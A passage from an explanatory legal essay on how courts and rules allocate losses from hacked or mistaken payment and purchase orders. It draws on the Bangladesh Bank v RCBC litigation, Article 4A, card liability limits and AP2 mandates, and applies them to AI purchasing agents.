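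In *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, Masley (2023) rejected RCBC's argument that the case did not belong in New York because its employees had acted in the Philippines and the harm began with the hack in Bangladesh. Masley reasoned that RCBC had held dollar accounts in New York for decades, the stolen money had allegedly passed through its US accounts, and the harm occurred when the Fed paid the orders. Masley also found that the alleged facts, including that a branch's security cameras were out of order from February 4 to 9, 2016, were enough to support a claim that RCBC had joined the conspiracy. At that stage the court had to draw inferences in Bangladesh Bank's favor. RCBC appealed and said the ruling was not a finding of liability (The Manila Times, 2023).

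In February 2024 an appeals court dismissed three claims based on conversion (wrongfully taking or keeping someone's property) but let the case proceed (Inquirer, *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist*, 2024). It also found that New York had no jurisdiction over four of the individual defendants (New York Appellate Digest). RCBC's own suit for more than 100 million pesos in damages failed in the Philippines in 2022 because the court there had no jurisdiction over Bangladesh Bank (BusinessMirror, *RCBC loses in damage suit vs Bangladesh central bank*, 2022).

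The New York case was still at the evidence stage in spring 2026. A former governor of Bangladesh Bank was due to testify on April 10 (The Financial Express, *Ex-BB chief Mansur to testify in NY court on April 10*, 2026). The two banks also disputed whether Helen Yuchengco Dee, who chaired RCBC, had to testify, according to the papers listed in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Masley, 2026). The April 21 order let RCBC keep documents about the Philippine central bank's investigation out of the public file but did not end the case.

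Bangladesh has also tried its own courts. In September 2025 its police announced that a Dhaka court had ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). The order does not by itself transfer money out of the Philippines, and the head of the police investigation said the government would seek its return under a United Nations convention and Philippine law, UNB reported. The order covers the full $81 million, although Bangladesh Bank had already recovered some of it. The same official mentioned $68,000 returned from the Philippines, which is about what remained for RCBC to freeze in 2016. The criminal investigation is still unfinished.

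Nearly 11 years after the theft, Bangladesh Bank still bears most of the loss from the payments sent to the Philippines. Even a customer with a good claim must go without the money while the courts decide.

### When an agent sends the order

Article 4A applies if the pump maker's agent instructs a bank to transfer money. If an intruder takes over the agent, the pump maker will usually bear the loss, because the order came through its own systems. The result is less clear if there is no intruder and the agent pays the wrong company because it misread a web page. The bank would argue that the pump maker authorized the agent to make payments and is bound by them. The pump maker might reply that it never authorized this payment, and that whoever wrote the page had no access to its systems. Either argument might succeed, because Article 4A's drafters were not thinking of software that can misunderstand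 its instructions.

An order for bearings is not a payment order, so Article 4A does not apply to it. Under general US agency law, a company is not normally bound by an order that a stranger places in its name. It may be bound if its own conduct gave the supplier reason to believe the stranger had authority, or if it carelessly let the supplier believe this. A supplier that ships to an intruder's rented warehouse may therefore have no claim against the pump maker unless their contract makes the pump maker responsible for every order placed with its credentials.

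The pump maker has a weaker case if its own agent makes the mistake. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A company that lets an agent place orders will probably have to honor an order for 4,000 bearings when it wanted 40. It may not have to if the supplier had reason to know the order was a mistake, as a supplier that has shipped 40 a month for years might.

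If a broker placed the order in the pump maker's name without its authorization, the supplier may be able to recover its loss from the broker, even if the broker honestly believed the order was genuine. Under agency law, someone who makes a contract in another's name implicitly promises to have the authority to do so. The supplier therefore has a reason to check whether the broker could afford to pay.

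### What card rules cover

US law protects card users better than it protects companies that send bank transfers. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, though a business that gives cards to ten or more employees can agree to accept more liability. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized use of a debit card to $50 if the consumer reports the card missing within two business days of discovering the loss. The limits are higher after that.

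These limits apply only to unauthorized use. Credit card use is unauthorized if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. Suppose a user gives an agent a card and asks for running shoes, and the agent buys hiking boots. Because the user let the agent use the card, the bank may treat this as an unwanted purchase rather than fraud. The user would then depend on the shop's returns policy. An intruder who uses the agent to buy boots for someone else looks much more like a thief with a stolen card.

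With debit cards, if a consumer gives someone the means to use an account, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. A bank could argue that the same rule applies when a consumer gives login details to the company behind an agent.

Card networks' own rules then divide the loss between the banks and the merchant. The merchant usually bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase, but the cardholder's bank often bears it if that bank confirmed the cardholder's identity during the purchase. As under Article 4A, completing an agreed check can shift the loss to someone else.

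### What AP2's records can prove

An AP2 mandate would give the parties better evidence than an ordinary card payment, because it records what someone signed. It is less useful for deciding who should pay:

| Dispute | What the mandates can show | What they leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The user denies approving a purchase | The user's key, or an agent provider's, signed for it | Who controlled the key at the time |
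| The agent bought the wrong item within its limits | The purchase matched the signed limits | Whether the user must pay for the agent's mistake |
| The purchase exceeded the limits | A company that was supposed to check it failed to do so | How the merchant and the credential provider share the loss |
| The agent used a single-purchase mandate twice | Both purchases relied on the same mandate | Who should have kept count |
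| An intruder used an agent provider's key | The provider vouched for an approval that never happened | Whether the provider must compensate the merchant |

The records are most useful when a purchase exceeded the user's limits. If the user allowed $200 and the agent spent $240, comparing the two mandates shows the error without anyone having to reconstruct what the agent was trying to do.

They could also work against the user. If the agent drafts the limits wrongly and the user signs them, the mandate supports the merchant, while the evidence of what the user asked for is in a conversation that AP2 doesn't record. A user who wants to contest the purchase would need a copy of that conversation.

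### Who should pay?

Banco del Austro in effect argued that the receiver of an instruction should bear more of the loss because it can often check the instruction with little effort, as Wells Fargo could have done with the odd hours and amounts. Wells Fargo in effect argued that the party that controls the endpoint should bear the loss because only that party can secure it.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Neither view is right in every case. Suppose, for example, that the pump maker has a 2% chance each year of a break-in that would cost $40,000 in stolen bearings, an expected loss of $800 a year. It could halve the risk by spending $300 a year on security. Its four suppliers could instead spend $50 each to confirm new delivery addresses, which would prevent 80% of the loss.

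| Who takes precautions | Annual cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| The pump maker | $300 | $400 | $700 |
| The suppliers | $200 | $160 | $360 |
| Both | $500 | $80 | $580 |

Here the suppliers should bear the loss, because that gives them a reason to make the cheaper and more effective check. But if the intruder can resell the bearings from the pump maker's own loading dock, confirming new addresses might prevent only 10% of the loss. The suppliers would then spend $200 to save $80, and it would be better for the pump maker to spend its $300.

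Each view also has a practical weakness. If receivers always pay, the pump maker has less reason to protect its agent, and suppliers may refuse small customers or delay their orders. If the compromised party always pays, a receiver can ignore warnings it already has, as the Fed's procedures allowed in 2016. A small company may also be unable to cover a large theft, leaving the receiver with the loss.

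Article 4A's middle position seems better than either extreme. The compromised party pays, but only if the receiver's check was reasonable for that customer. But "commercially reasonable" is vague, and after at least a year and a half of litigation, Banco del Austro and Wells Fargo still had no ruling on what it required.

Companies that trade through agents can write more precise contracts. The pump maker and its supplier could agree that the supplier will telephone to confirm every new address and any order over twice the usual size. If the supplier makes these calls to the agreed number and an intruder still gets the bearings, the pump maker pays. If the supplier skips a call that would have exposed the false order, it pays. The contract should also cover orders placed through brokers, because a supplier that has never dealt with the pump maker has no agreement with it.
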